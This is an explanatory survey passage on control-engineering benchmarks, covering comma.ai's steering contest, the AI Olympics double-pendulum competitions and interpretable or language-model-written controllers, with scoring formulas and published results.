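The company comma.ai runs a public contest on a task much closer to everyday control engineering. Its driver-assistance software, openpilot, sets a target lateral (sideways) acceleration for the car, and a low-level controller then computes the steering command needed to achieve it. That command depends on factors such as the car's speed, the sideways tilt of the road and the stiffness of the tyres. The company says its classical controllers cause noticeable driving problems, partly because some assume that lateral acceleration is proportional to steering torque, which is not true of some cars, such as the Chevrolet Bolt EUV.

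According to the official instructions, *comma Controls Challenge v2*, contestants steer a learned simulator called TinyPhysics. It is a neural network that predicts the car's next lateral acceleration from its recent motion, the road's tilt and the steering command, then uses that prediction as an input for the next one. The company trained it to mimic a simple physics model of a car with realistic driving noise. A good score therefore shows that a controller can steer this imitation, not that it can steer a real car. The cost of a run, where lower is better, is

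total cost = 50 × tracking cost + jerk cost

The tracking cost is 100 times the average squared difference between the actual and target lateral acceleration. The jerk cost is 100 times the average squared rate of change of the actual lateral acceleration. For example, if a car's lateral acceleration were always 0.1 m/s² off target, the tracking cost would be 1, which would add 50 to the total. If its lateral acceleration also changed by 0.05 m/s² in every 0.1-second step, the jerk would be 0.5 m/s³, which would add another 25, for a total of 75.

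The official score is an average over 5,000 stretches of driving. A copy of the rules in Outscal's *Comma Controls Challenge* requires a total below 100 for the leaderboard. In *the last question*, the contestant utkarshgill (2026) reports a score of about 85 for the PID controller supplied as a baseline. This controller uses default gains and ignores the next 50 steps of the planned route, which every contestant's controller receives, so a better simple controller should be possible.

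After its own experiments, comma.ai wrote that no generic machine-learning solution had yet achieved a competitive score. The experiments began with a toy problem in which a cart follows a moving target along a line. PPO solved this in under a second, while CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, took 500 times as long. PPO still performed well after the company added noise, limits on the commands and a penalty for changing them abruptly.

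On the steering task, the ranking reversed. PPO improved during training but never reached a good score, while CMA-ES found the best PID gains in under ten minutes, using 20 stretches of driving. CMA-ES then tuned a custom feedback controller with six parameters to a cost of 48.0. The company suspected that the simulator's noise hurt PPO, but it did not isolate the noise as the cause and said the reason was not obvious. Each noisy prediction feeds into later ones, so the errors can form patterns over time, and PPO has to identify which individual commands led to a good result. CMA-ES doesn't have to, because it compares only the average cost of whole runs.

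Its statement about machine learning is now only partly true. In 2026, utkarshgill reported a network trained with PPO that had a cost of 42.2 on 5,000 routes, about half that of the PID baseline. It also beat the company's six-parameter controller, but by only about six points and with roughly 200,000 parameters or more. Learned networks can therefore compete, but this one was tailored to the task, and utkarshgill judged that a generic setup would only match the PID baseline. One of its inputs was the curvature of the road, which is the same for a given corner at any speed. Adding curvature cut the cost of an earlier network, trained to imitate the PID controller, from 130 to 75. The final network also issued changes in steering instead of absolute commands, so that one noisy command did less damage.

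Programming mistakes may also explain why PPO struggles, according to the same account. For months, PPO training made utkarshgill's imitation network worse. The training reward omitted the factor of 50 on tracking, miscalculated jerk by a factor of 100, and scored each command using the car's state before the command had taken effect. Noise also mattered, since running each route ten times and comparing the results within that route lowered the cost from 43.7 to 42.2.

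Most of the network's remaining cost comes from the simulator's noise rather than from poor steering. When utkarshgill turned the noise off, the cost fell from 42 to about 10 or 11. The simulator seeds its noise from each route's file name, so the noise on a given route is the same every time. A search given this noise in advance reached a cost of 18.3, but utkarshgill did not submit it because it only solved known routes.

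In the video *Comma.ai Controls Challenge*, another contestant says the leaders seem to have designed a separate controller for each stretch of driving. Their own entry used model predictive control with a fitted model of the car, and would have ranked 54th. The entries utkarshgill had seen that scored below 40 all used a separate search for each stretch, and they would probably lose much of their advantage if the organisers changed the random seeds.

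## A double pendulum on real hardware: the AI Olympics contest

The AI Olympics with RealAIGym runs controllers on a physical machine as well as in simulation, unlike the walking robots and the steering contest, which exist only in software. It therefore shows whether a good score in simulation carries over to hardware. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has held four editions with partner institutions since 2023. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the 2024 edition, and the organisers and all four finalist teams are among its writers.

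The double pendulum has two rigid links, 0.2 and 0.3 metres long, joined end to end and hanging from a fixed pivot, with an extra mass of half a kilogram. The controller has to swing both links up from rest and balance them upright, but it can drive only one joint. The pendubot version drives the shoulder, where the upper link meets the pivot, and the acrobot version drives the elbow between the links. The motion is chaotic, so a small error in a forecast grows quickly.

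### Rules and scores

The 2024 contest had three phases. Teams began in simulation, and those with the four best controllers advanced. These teams then operated the real pendulum over the internet and recorded its motion. The last phase took place at a robotics conference, where teams could adjust their controllers before the final.

In the final, the organisers ran each controller ten times on each version of the pendulum, for ten seconds at a time. A run succeeded if the tip of the pendulum ended more than 0.45 metres above the pivot, out of a possible 0.5. Both motors added bursts of torque at random moments to imitate pushes. The teams knew the statistical distribution of these bursts but not when they would come.

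The performance score of a run is

performance = s × [1 − (1/5) × Σ tanh(wᵢ·cᵢ)]

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The five costs cᵢ measure the time taken to swing up, the energy used, the size of the torques, how abruptly the torque changes, and the speed of the joints. Each has a fixed weight wᵢ. The function tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1, so a very bad result on one cost takes away at most a fifth of the score.

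For example, a simulated pendubot run in *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic* (Faust, Maraqten and colleagues, 2024) took 1.18 seconds to swing up and used 7.76 joules, with a torque cost of 2.37, a smoothness cost of 0.014 and a velocity cost of 68.42. The simulation weights, in the same order, are π/20, π/60, π/20, 10π and π/400. They turn these five measurements into penalties of 0.18, 0.39, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.49, which average 0.37, so the run scores 0.63. On hardware, the weight on torque is five times smaller and the weight on smoothness 40 times smaller, so simulated and real scores are not on the same scale.

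The robustness score comes from simulation alone:

robustness = 1 − (1/6) × Σ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of failed swing-ups in the i-th of six tests. The tests introduce errors in the pendulum's assumed physical parameters, noise in the measured velocities, noise in the torque, a sluggish motor, delayed measurements, and random pushes. The push test uses 50 random patterns, and the others raise the severity in 21 steps.

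### MC-PILCO and AR-EAPO

All four finalists used reinforcement learning. MC-PILCO, from the University of Padova and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, learns a model of the pendulum and trains its policy inside that model. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the pendulum and record the angles, velocities and torques.
2. Fit a Gaussian process for each joint. This is a statistical model that predicts how much the joint's velocity will change by the next time step, and how uncertain that prediction is.
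3. Simulate many copies of the pendulum, called particles, under the current policy. Each particle's next state is a random draw from the model's prediction, so the particles spread out where the model is unsure.
4. Average the cost over the particles, and adjust the policy by gradient descent to reduce it.

The cost function depends only on how far the two angles are from upright. It is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far from it. For the 2024 final, the team also trained the policy against disturbances by adding random torques to the simulated particles. These torques were drawn from the same distribution as the contest's pushes.

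Turcato, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Learning control of underactuated double pendulum with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the form of the policy:

u = u_max × tanh( Σ (wᵢ/u_max) × exp(−dᵢ²) )

Each term of the sum is a bump centred on some state of the pendulum. It contributes most of its weight wᵢ when the distance dᵢ between the actual state and that centre is small, and almost nothing when the distance is large. The tanh keeps the torque within its limit. Six numbers describe the state: two velocities, and the sine and cosine of each angle. Each bump has seven parameters, six for its centre and one for its weight, and all the bumps share a table of 36 numbers that sets their shape. Turcato and colleagues do not give the number of bumps, but a policy with 200 would have 1,436 parameters.

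AR-EAPO, from Korea University, trains a neural network in the organisers' simulator and builds no model of its own. Choe, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Average-Reward Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Underactuated Double Pendulum Tasks*, present it as a way to avoid elaborate rewards. Their cost is quadratic, like that of the linear quadratic regulator. The training differs from most reinforcement learning because it does not discount later rewards. It maximises

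average reward per step + τ × average entropy

where entropy measures how random the commands are, and τ sets how much that randomness counts. Balancing at the top leaves little room for random commands, so during training the policy keeps letting the pendulum drop and swinging it up again. It therefore practises from many different states. Wiebe and colleagues credit this variety for the policy's robustness, but they do not report a version trained without the entropy term, which would test the idea.

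As Choe and colleagues say, the AR-EAPO algorithm needs no system model, but it trained in a simulator, which is a model of the pendulum. The organisers had measured the physical parameters for that simulator.

### HistorySAC and EvolSAC

The other two finalists extended SAC, the deep method from the simulated walking tasks. HistorySAC, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives the network the last 12 velocity measurements as well as the current state, because a short history of the links' motion contains information about their masses that a single state lacks. Faust and colleagues also recorded the real pendulum and searched for physical parameters that made the simulator reproduce its motion. They matched only the first 1.5 seconds of each recording, because later motion was too sensitive to fit. Repeated searches gave different parameters, so they trained on several sets.

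EvolSAC, also from Padova, addresses the problem that the contest score depends on the whole run, whereas SAC needs a reward at every step. Calì, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic*, first trained the network with a substitute reward at each step, based on the pendulum's energy. An evolutionary search then varied the network's weights and kept changes that improved the actual score. The search raised the score from 0.504 to 0.524 on the acrobot and from 0.567 to 0.596 on the pendubot, and took about eight more hours of computing.

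The table shows what each method needed. The training figures are from Wiebe and colleagues, and the parameter counts follow from the network descriptions.

| Method | Real data for training | Training time | Commands per second | Policy parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 30–40 seconds | 3–4 hours | 33 | 7 per bump, plus 36 |
| AR-EAPO | None | About 100 minutes | 500 | About 67,000 |
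| HistorySAC | 15 seconds | 3–4 hours | 500 | Over 1 million |
| EvolSAC | None | About 16 hours | 500 | Probably about 67,000 |

The figure for AR-EAPO assumes four inputs and two layers of 256 neurons. EvolSAC's software library defaults to layers of that size, and Calì and colleagues list no change to the default.

### The reversal on the acrobot

The simulated scores were a poor guide to what happened on the real acrobot:

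| Acrobot | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Real successes | Average real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.03 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.34 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.36 |

HistorySAC came first in simulation and almost never worked on the machine, while MC-PILCO came last in simulation and never failed. On the pendubot the gap was smaller, and AR-EAPO won by a hundredth of a point:

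| Pendubot | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Real successes | Average real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.68 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.66 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |
| EvolSAC | 0.60 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.48 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 | 0.64 |

MC-PILCO's simulated and real results come from different policies, which helps explain its turnaround. The team trained one policy for the simulator and another from recordings of the real pendulum. The robustness tests change the pendulum without allowing retraining, which is hard on a method that learns one particular machine. In the final, the method had to learn only one machine. The low robustness score could still matter for a product with thousands of slightly different copies. The low performance score arises because MC-PILCO's cost function leaves out energy, speed and smoothness, all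 of which affect the contest score.

HistorySAC's failure is stronger evidence against relying on simulation. Its simulated scores on the acrobot were almost the same as AR-EAPO's, but on the real hardware it succeeded once and AR-EAPO succeeded eight times. Testing with six kinds of simulated disturbance did not reveal this difference.

The average score also understates how much the two best acrobot controllers differed in reliability. AR-EAPO failed in two of its ten runs but finished only 0.02 behind MC-PILCO, because its successful runs averaged about 0.42 against MC-PILCO's 0.36. A safety engineer would probably care more about the two failures than about the difference in score. But ten runs are too few to establish reliability, since even ten successes in ten runs would only rule out failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence.

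### What the contest says about cheap training and small policies

MC-PILCO learned a useful controller for a chaotic machine from 30 to 40 seconds of real operation, a great advantage where every trial run is slow or risky. However, AR-EAPO trained in about half the time or less. MC-PILCO's low command rate helped keep its computation manageable. Wiebe and colleagues say that the computation for the Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the command rate, so moving from 33 to 500 commands per second would multiply it by roughly 3,500. The team also set most of the training options by hand, drawing on similar applications, and the 30 to 40 seconds do not include that effort.

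Real data alone does not explain the ranking. AR-EAPO won a track without using any for training. HistorySAC, like MC-PILCO, used some, but only to adjust the parameters of a fixed set of equations. MC-PILCO's Gaussian processes could also learn effects that the equations left out, such as unusual friction. This may be why MC-PILCO's data was more useful, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell from the contest.

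The evidence on whether a policy's size affects its transfer is weaker still. HistorySAC had by far the largest policy and did badly on the acrobot, but EvolSAC, whose network was probably the same size as AR-EAPO's, did worse than HistorySAC on both versions of the pendulum. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to train large and small policies with the same method and data.

The teams also differed in on-site tuning. The EvolSAC team could not attend the conference, so it did not adjust its controller to the final setup. Calì and colleagues had earlier retrained the controller with randomised physics, and in remote tests on the pendubot it then succeeded in 80% of runs without pushes and in 30% to 80% with them. The team's absence may therefore partly explain the 20% in the final.

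The contest did not score interpretability. MC-PILCO's formula fits on one line, but to predict a command, a person would have to add up many overlapping bump-shaped functions in six dimensions. The contest therefore gives no reason to think that readability helped any finalist.

### Handing over to a linear controller

An entry from the 2023 contest used a readable controller for part of the task. Zhang, Sathuluri and Zimmermann (2023), in *Solving the swing-up and balance task for the Acrobot and Pendubot*, trained a SAC network to swing the pendulum up and used a linear quadratic regulator to balance it. Near the top, the pendulum's motion is close to linear, so four fixed gains are enough.

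The difficulty is deciding when to switch. A linear regulator has a region of attraction, the set of states from which it will bring the pendulum to rest upright. Zhang and colleagues estimated this region from the equations of motion and approximated it as

(x − x*)ᵀ S (x − x*) ≤ ρ

where x is the current state and x* the upright one. The left side is the total cost that the regulator would still run up from x, according to the linear model, and ρ is the largest value for which the regulator should still succeed. The program checked the inequality at every step, using the regulator's command if it held and the network's if not.

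The pendulum also had to arrive slowly enough for the regulator to catch it. Zhang and colleagues added a reward of 500 for getting near the top and 10,000 for entering the region. On the acrobot they had to penalise high speeds, because a policy could otherwise collect reward by spinning. Tuning these rewards and penalties took a long time. At 100 commands per second the pendulum oscillated heavily after the handover, and raising the rate to 500 reduced the oscillation.

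In simulation, the combination scored 0.801 for performance and 0.916 for robustness on the pendubot, and 0.722 and 0.747 on the acrobot. The combination gives an engineer a small, checkable rule for the most delicate part of the task. But the region is only as accurate as the model it is based on, and nothing guarantees that the network will reach the region. According to Turcato and colleagues, MC-PILCO won the 2023 contest.

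### Model predictive control takes over

The 2025 edition made the task harder. DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025) describes 60-second runs in which the system switched the controller off at up to 15 random moments and put the pendulum into a random state each time. The score was the share of the run that the pendulum spent upright.

These rules exposed a weakness in the organisers' baseline, a classical controller that follows a single swing-up path worked out in advance, using linear gains that change along the way. In the 2024 simulation it had scored 0.504 for performance and 0.607 for robustness on the acrobot, well ahead of MC-PILCO. *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Turcato, Calì and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored below 0.1 on both the acrobot and the pendubot under the 2025 rules. MC-PILCO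 scored 0.292 on the acrobot and 0.468 on the pendubot after its team trained it from gradually more varied starting positions.

Model predictive control, which has no trained policy, won both tracks. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (Burchard and Stark, 2025) describes the winning controller, which used the pendulum's equations to plan half a second ahead. On the real acrobot, it averaged 0.755, against 0.616 for AR-EAPO and 0.566 for MC-PILCO (DFKI, *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results*). Simulation had again ranked the controllers differently, with AR-EAPO ahead of the eventual winner by 0.658 to 0.63 on the acrobot (DFKI, *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results*) and by 0.759 to 0.726 on the pendubot (DFKI, *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results*).

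The winning controller is only partly readable. Its equations are standard physics and its few cost weights have clear meanings, so an engineer can see what it is designed to achieve. But each command comes from a numerical optimisation that nobody could follow by hand, and the program needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Both winners work at DFKI, which runs the hardware, so they may have known the pendulum better than their rivals did.

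In 2026 the organisers withheld the pendulum's physical parameters and had teams develop their controllers directly on remote hardware. Both finalists used model predictive control (MPC), so the final did not compare MPC with a learned policy. Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026) won with *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, and their laboratory's announcement, *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (LAR, 2026), confirms first place on both the acrobot and the pendubot.

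The original plan for that final was a better test of how quickly controllers can be trained. Each controller would have had 300 seconds to adapt to an unfamiliar pendulum and keep it upright, and time spent on tuning would have counted against the score. But teams struggled in the qualifying round, and the organisers kept the same pendulums, as DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026) explains. The other finalist's paper, *System Identification and acados-Based NMPC for Swing-Up Control* (2026), still lists setting up the controller on an unseen pendulum as an open problem.

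## Searching for readable control programs: the Interpretable Control Competition and language-model search

The Interpretable Control Competition scores controllers on both readability and performance, unlike the AI Olympics. It is held at GECCO, a yearly conference on evolutionary search methods. Its organisers, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), argue in *Interpretable Control Competition* that safety-critical control systems need to be transparent as well as accurate. They say people neglect interpretability because they consider it secondary and have no objective way to measure it.

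### Tasks and scoring

The 2024 edition set a discrete problem and a continuous one. In the discrete problem, the controller played 2048, a puzzle on a four-by-four grid of numbered tiles. Each move slides all the tiles in one of four directions, and equal tiles that meet merge into one with double the value. A new tile then appears at random, and the player wins by making a 2048 tile. The continuous problem called for commands that can take any value in a range, such as a motor's torque. Domain experts judged how interpretable the entries were.

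The 2025 edition used the Atari game Pong, which the controller had to play from the screen. Pong is a revealing test because a network can play it well while relying on a misleading cue. According to the competition's web page, *Interpretable Control Competition*, entrants could use up to 200,000 games of 18,000 steps each, or 3.6 billion steps, to search for a controller. They could use any method, although the organisers encouraged evolutionary ones. The organisers also hoped to learn from a human panel what makes a policy easier to interpret.

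Each entry gets one rank for performance and another for interpretability. The overall score is their geometric mean, and the lowest score wins:

score = √(performance rank × interpretability rank)

An entry ranked first for performance and fourth for interpretability scores √(1 × 4) = 2, the same as an entry ranked second for both (√(2 × 2) = 2). An ordinary average would have put the balanced entry ahead, with 2 against 2.5. The geometric mean favours entries that excel on one criterion, because moving from second to first halves the product of the ranks, while moving from tenth to ninth cuts it by only a tenth.

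This rule is questionable for safety-critical control because a high rank for readability can make up for poor performance. An entry ranked first for readability and ninth for performance would tie with one ranked third for both, however badly the ninth-place controller controlled the plant. Ranks also don't show whether the best entry won by 1% or by a factor of ten.

The outcome can depend on who else enters. Suppose a new entry performs badly but is slightly more readable than the one ranked first for performance and fourth for interpretability. The older entry drops to fifth for interpretability and now scores √5 ≈ 2.24, so it loses to the balanced entry, although neither of those two controllers has changed.

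GECCO (2024) lists two winning teams for the discrete problem and one for the continuous problem. SIGEVO, which runs the conference, listed the competition again for 2026, but the 2025 and 2026 results do not appear to be public.

### A winning player of 2048

*EvoAL2048* (Berger, Plump and Drechsler, 2024) describes one of the two discrete winners. The team wrote ten simple queries about the board, such as whether a move is possible or how many points two successive moves would earn. An evolutionary search then combined these queries into conditions for making each move. It began with 100 random policies, scored each on six games, and produced the next generation by changing conditions or swapping parts between policies. The contest's budget of 200,000 games allowed 333 generations.

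The best program numbers the directions from 0 to 3 and works down this list:

1. Move in direction 2 if moving 2 then 3 would earn more than 1 then 0, or if 2 twice would earn more than 3 then 2.
2. Otherwise, move in direction 3 if 1 then 0 would earn less than 3 then 2, or if direction 1 is blocked.
3. Otherwise, move in direction 2 if 2 then 3 would earn more than 1 twice, or if 2 then 1 would earn more than 0 then 1.
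4. Otherwise, move in direction 1.

Anyone can use the list to work out the program's move for a given board, and Berger and colleagues say the list explains precisely why the program made that move. The list does not explain why these comparisons lead to good play.

The list does show that the program never moves in direction 0. If that is the only legal direction, the program picks a move that cannot change the board. It has no memory, so it repeats that move for as long as the board stays the same. Berger and colleagues noticed the missing direction and assumed that this situation was very rare. Their program could reach the 2048 tile, but its highest tile averaged 1,276, so it must have missed 2048 in more than a third of its games.

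### SMoSE: eight linear controllers and a router

The winners of the continuous problem were the five researchers who published SMoSE, the set of switching linear rules tested on the simulated walking robots. SMoSE was probably their winning entry, but GECCO's list gives their names and not their method.

SMoSE stands for sparse mixture of shallow experts. Each of its eight experts is a linear controller, and a router decides which one is in charge:

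1. The router computes a score for each expert, as a weighted sum of the robot's measurements.
2. The expert with the highest score takes control for one step.
3. That expert multiplies the same measurements by its own gains to get the torques.

Vincze and colleagues trained the router and the experts together using SAC, with a penalty to keep the router from using only a few experts. A neural network scored the commands during training but is not part of the finished controller. They also fitted small decision trees to the router's choices, which makes the switching easier to read.

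On Walker2d, the controller has 1,872 parameters, of which 360 are active at each step. These totals imply 144 parameters in the router and 216 in each expert. Half of an expert's parameters appear to control the random variation in its commands during training. Vincze and colleagues remove this variation after training, which would leave 252 parameters in use at each step. That is a small number for a learned controller, but checking the calculation by hand would still be tedious.

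Vincze and colleagues also trained neural networks with SAC to separate the effect of size from that of structure. One network had about as many parameters as SMoSE uses at each step, another had about as many as SMoSE has in total, and the largest had roughly 70,000 to 77,000. The table gives average returns.

| Task | SMoSE | Network, same active size | Network, same total size | Large network |
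|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 7,214 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,163 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,076 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 |

SMoSE did best on Walker2d, where it scored only 3% below a network with 73,484 parameters. But the smallest network beat it on four of the six tasks. The readable structure therefore often reduced performance even at the same size, although the gap on Hopper is within the spread between runs.

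Vincze and colleagues also interpret each expert, using approximate formulas that keep only the largest gains. Their main example is Reacher, an arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. When expert 6 is in charge, the torque on the second joint is roughly

−6.2·x_T + 5.4·y_T + 5.2·(y_f − y_T)

where x_T and y_T are the target's coordinates and y_f is the fingertip's vertical coordinate. The second term seems to make the torque depend strongly on y_T. But y_T also appears in the last term with a minus sign, and the two nearly cancel, leaving −6.2·x_T + 5.2·y_f + 0.2·y_T. Reading one gain at a time would give the wrong idea of what the rule does.

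Some of the other experts seem to move the fingertip away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that one of them builds momentum for later steps. This is plausible, but the expert's formula is not enough to confirm it, because the effect depends on which experts take over next. The effect of a torque on the fingertip also depends on the arm's current angles, which the simplified formulas leave out.

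### Evolving formulas

Genetic programming evolves the structure of a formula as well as the numbers in it. *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming* (Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson, 2024) tests two versions on eight simulated control tasks. In Cartesian genetic programming, a policy is a graph whose nodes apply operations such as addition, sine or "greater than" to the outputs of earlier nodes. In linear genetic programming, a policy is a short list of instructions that each do one calculation and store the result.

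Nadizar's doctoral thesis, *Towards Bio-Inspired Interpretable Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, gives a fuller account. Each generation had 100 policies. The ten best survived, and the search made 90 new ones by altering policies that had done well in small random contests. A policy's score was its median return over five runs. The graphs could have at most 50 nodes and the lists at most 15 instructions.

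One of the evolved lists controls the Swimmer, a chain of three links with a motor at each of its two joints. Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles, ω₁ and ω₂ are the speeds at which those angles change, and ω_f is the turning speed of the front link. With the storage locations renamed A, B and C, the program is:

1. A = θ₁ − ω_f
2. B = B − ω₂
3. C = A − ω₁
4. C = C + θ₂
5. B = B − θ₁

The program sends C to the first motor and B to the second. Line 1 starts from the first joint's angle and subtracts the front link's turning speed. Lines 3 and 4 subtract the first joint's own speed and add the second joint's angle. Lines 2 and 5 build the other torque from the second joint's speed and the first joint's angle, both with minus signs. Together they give

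first torque = θ₁ + θ₂ − ω_f − ω₁

second torque = −θ₁ − ω₂

Subtracting a joint's own speed probably acts like friction. Each torque also depends on the angle of the other joint, and Nadizar considers this dependence important for coordinating the movement.

Line 2 is easy to misread because it changes B before any line has given B a value. The formula for the second torque holds only if B starts at zero at every step. If the surrounding code kept the old value, B would accumulate over time and the controller's output would depend on earlier steps. A reader therefore has to know how the rest of the software calls these five lines.

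Cartesian genetic programming found a very different solution for the same robot:

first torque = θ₂³

second torque = 4(v_y − θ₁) − θ_f

where v_y is a component of the robot's velocity and θ_f is the angle of the front link. Since such different formulas can both make the robot swim, neither shows what swimming requires. Nadizar accepts that a full understanding would normally also require the equations of the simulator.

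On four of the eight tasks, including Swimmer, where they beat both, the evolved policies were not significantly worse than networks trained with PPO or SAC. They matched at least one of the two methods on three more tasks but lost to both on Ant. The networks used mostly default settings, so better tuning might have improved their results. The evolved policies were generally less than a third of the maximum allowed size, although the search did not reward small policies.

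The search exploited flaws in the task even though the controllers were small and readable. On Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, the evolved controllers moved slowly and cautiously, possibly because they received reward for staying upright. Some Hopper controllers scored up to 30,000 by exploiting a simulator error that let them fly. Nadizar points out that engineers could use the readable formulas to track down the error.

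The search also needed a lot of simulation. On Swimmer it used 100,000 evaluations of five runs each, or about 500 million steps, compared with one million for SMoSE. The evolved policies achieved a return of about 280 on that task, against 45 for SMoSE, but SMoSE scored higher on the other five tasks on which both were tested. The comparison is only approximate because Vincze and colleagues read the evolved policies' scores off published plots, and the two groups used different physics simulators. Kohler and colleagues likewise found that no single type of policy gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance across tasks.

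Evolved programs can now also play Pong from the screen. *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis* (2026), by Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues, reports an average score of 19.47 out of a possible 21, compared with 14.6 for human players. The team, which included two of the competition's organisers, also beat the human average at Bowling, by 172 to 161, but fell short at Freeway, by 26 to 30. They write that someone with expert knowledge could fully explain the behaviour of their player, though this claim does not come from a test with experts.

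### What people find interpretable

If readability depends on the reader, a search might do better by learning what each person finds readable. Nadizar tested this with 42 engineering and computer science students. Each student repeatedly saw two formulas and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A small neural network learned to predict these choices, and genetic programming used its predictions to search for formulas that were both accurate and interpretable to that student.

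The students then compared the personalised formulas with others of similar accuracy, without knowing which were which. The search had found the others using standard measures of simplicity. One was the number of components in the formula. Another also took account of operations such as logarithms and how many of them were nested. On average, the students preferred the formulas found with the standard measures.

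This does not show that everyone has the same idea of interpretability, because the network had barely learned the students' preferences. It received at most about 50 answers per student, and its predictions were only slightly more accurate than chance. The students were also unpaid and may not have known much about the subject matter. The formulas predicted house prices and the heating needs of buildings, so the experiment did not involve controllers.

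Nadizar later cites the experiment to justify using a controller's size as a proxy for its interpretability. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the students chose between formulas at a glance and did not have to predict what any of them would do. In a 2025 talk, *Interpretable Control Policies*, Nadizar says that interpretability is subjective and depends on the user and the task.

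Qian and colleagues showed participants clips of the original policy and its readable copy in action, and asked them to rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. Such ratings don't measure understanding, because someone can trust a controller after watching it work without understanding any of its rules.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can take over the job of proposing new programs. It has seen a great deal of human code, so its proposals are much more likely to run than random combinations of symbols, and they tend to look like something a person would write. Bosio and Mueller, whose pendulum program appeared earlier, used this loop:

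1. A person writes a description of the task, a trivial starting program and a function that scores programs in simulation.
2. The prompt shows the language model two of the best programs so far and asks for a better one.
3. The simulator runs each new program in closed loop with the plant and adds up the reward.
4. The search discards programs that crash or score badly and keeps the rest for later prompts.

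The search maintained ten separate populations of programs and periodically replaced the worst populations with the best programs from the others, which helped it avoid getting stuck on one idea. The language model never changed during the search, and it is not used when the controller runs. Bosio and Mueller used a model with 15 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Each search generated roughly 10,000 programs and took about ten hours.

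Their second task was to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. The best program is a series of tests on the positions and speeds of the ball and cup, and each test sets a target position for the cup. It is harder to follow than the pendulum program, partly because some of its code does nothing. For example, it tests whether the cup has moved beyond 0.8, but the cup cannot go beyond 0.25.

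Bosio and Mueller removed the useless tests and rewrote the program as a short formula, but they seem to have changed what it does. The original raises the cup if the ball's height is below −0.2, while their formula uses 0.2, so the two versions can give different commands when the ball is between those heights. If they can make this mistake while explaining their own short program, other readers can too.

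Readable code did make the program easier to improve. Bosio and Mueller watched the system run and noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They edited two lines to add a rule that lowers the cup's target slightly when the ball is well above it. A neural network could not be fixed this way. In 10,000 test runs, the new version failed to catch the ball within 15 seconds much less often than the original.

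Later searches have used stronger models and harder tasks. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also gives the model visual feedback on how each program behaves, and reports performance comparable to PPO on two standard benchmarks. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a 59-line program for landing a simulated spacecraft. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for PPO, but a 30% failure rate is far too high for safety-critical use.

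The programs are also getting longer. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write robot controllers that span several files. These reached 70.0% on Robosuite, a set of simulated robot tasks, where the previous record was 68.29%. The earlier system needed a language model to keep correcting the code during operation, but the new controllers don't. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call them interpretable, though reading several files of code takes much more work than reading a five-line program.

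The game 2048 shows how much the meaning of "readable" can vary. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a 153-line program that a language model wrote to play the game from the screen. The program identifies each tile by its colour and mostly moves up or left, whichever merges more tiles. This rule is easy to follow, and it reached the task's target of 1,024 points.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), two language models wrote game-playing programs that averaged 30,257 and 65,084 points, compared with 14,093 for the 2024 contest winner, though the test conditions differed. At least one of the models tried searching several moves ahead while allowing for random new tiles. A person can read the code for such a search but cannot easily work through all the boards it evaluates before a move.

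### A readable program that stalls

In the most detailed of these studies, *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for a simulated steel rolling mill. A rolling mill squeezes a hot slab between rollers several times until it reaches the right thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It must also bring the steel to a target temperature and grain size. The researchers gave the language model the simulator's reward code and background knowledge about the steel.

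Their 52 searches produced hundreds of programs over about 27 hours in total. Bosio and Mueller needed far more programs, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A typical search of 30 rounds took 40 minutes and used 5.7 million input tokens (pieces of text) and 129,000 output tokens.

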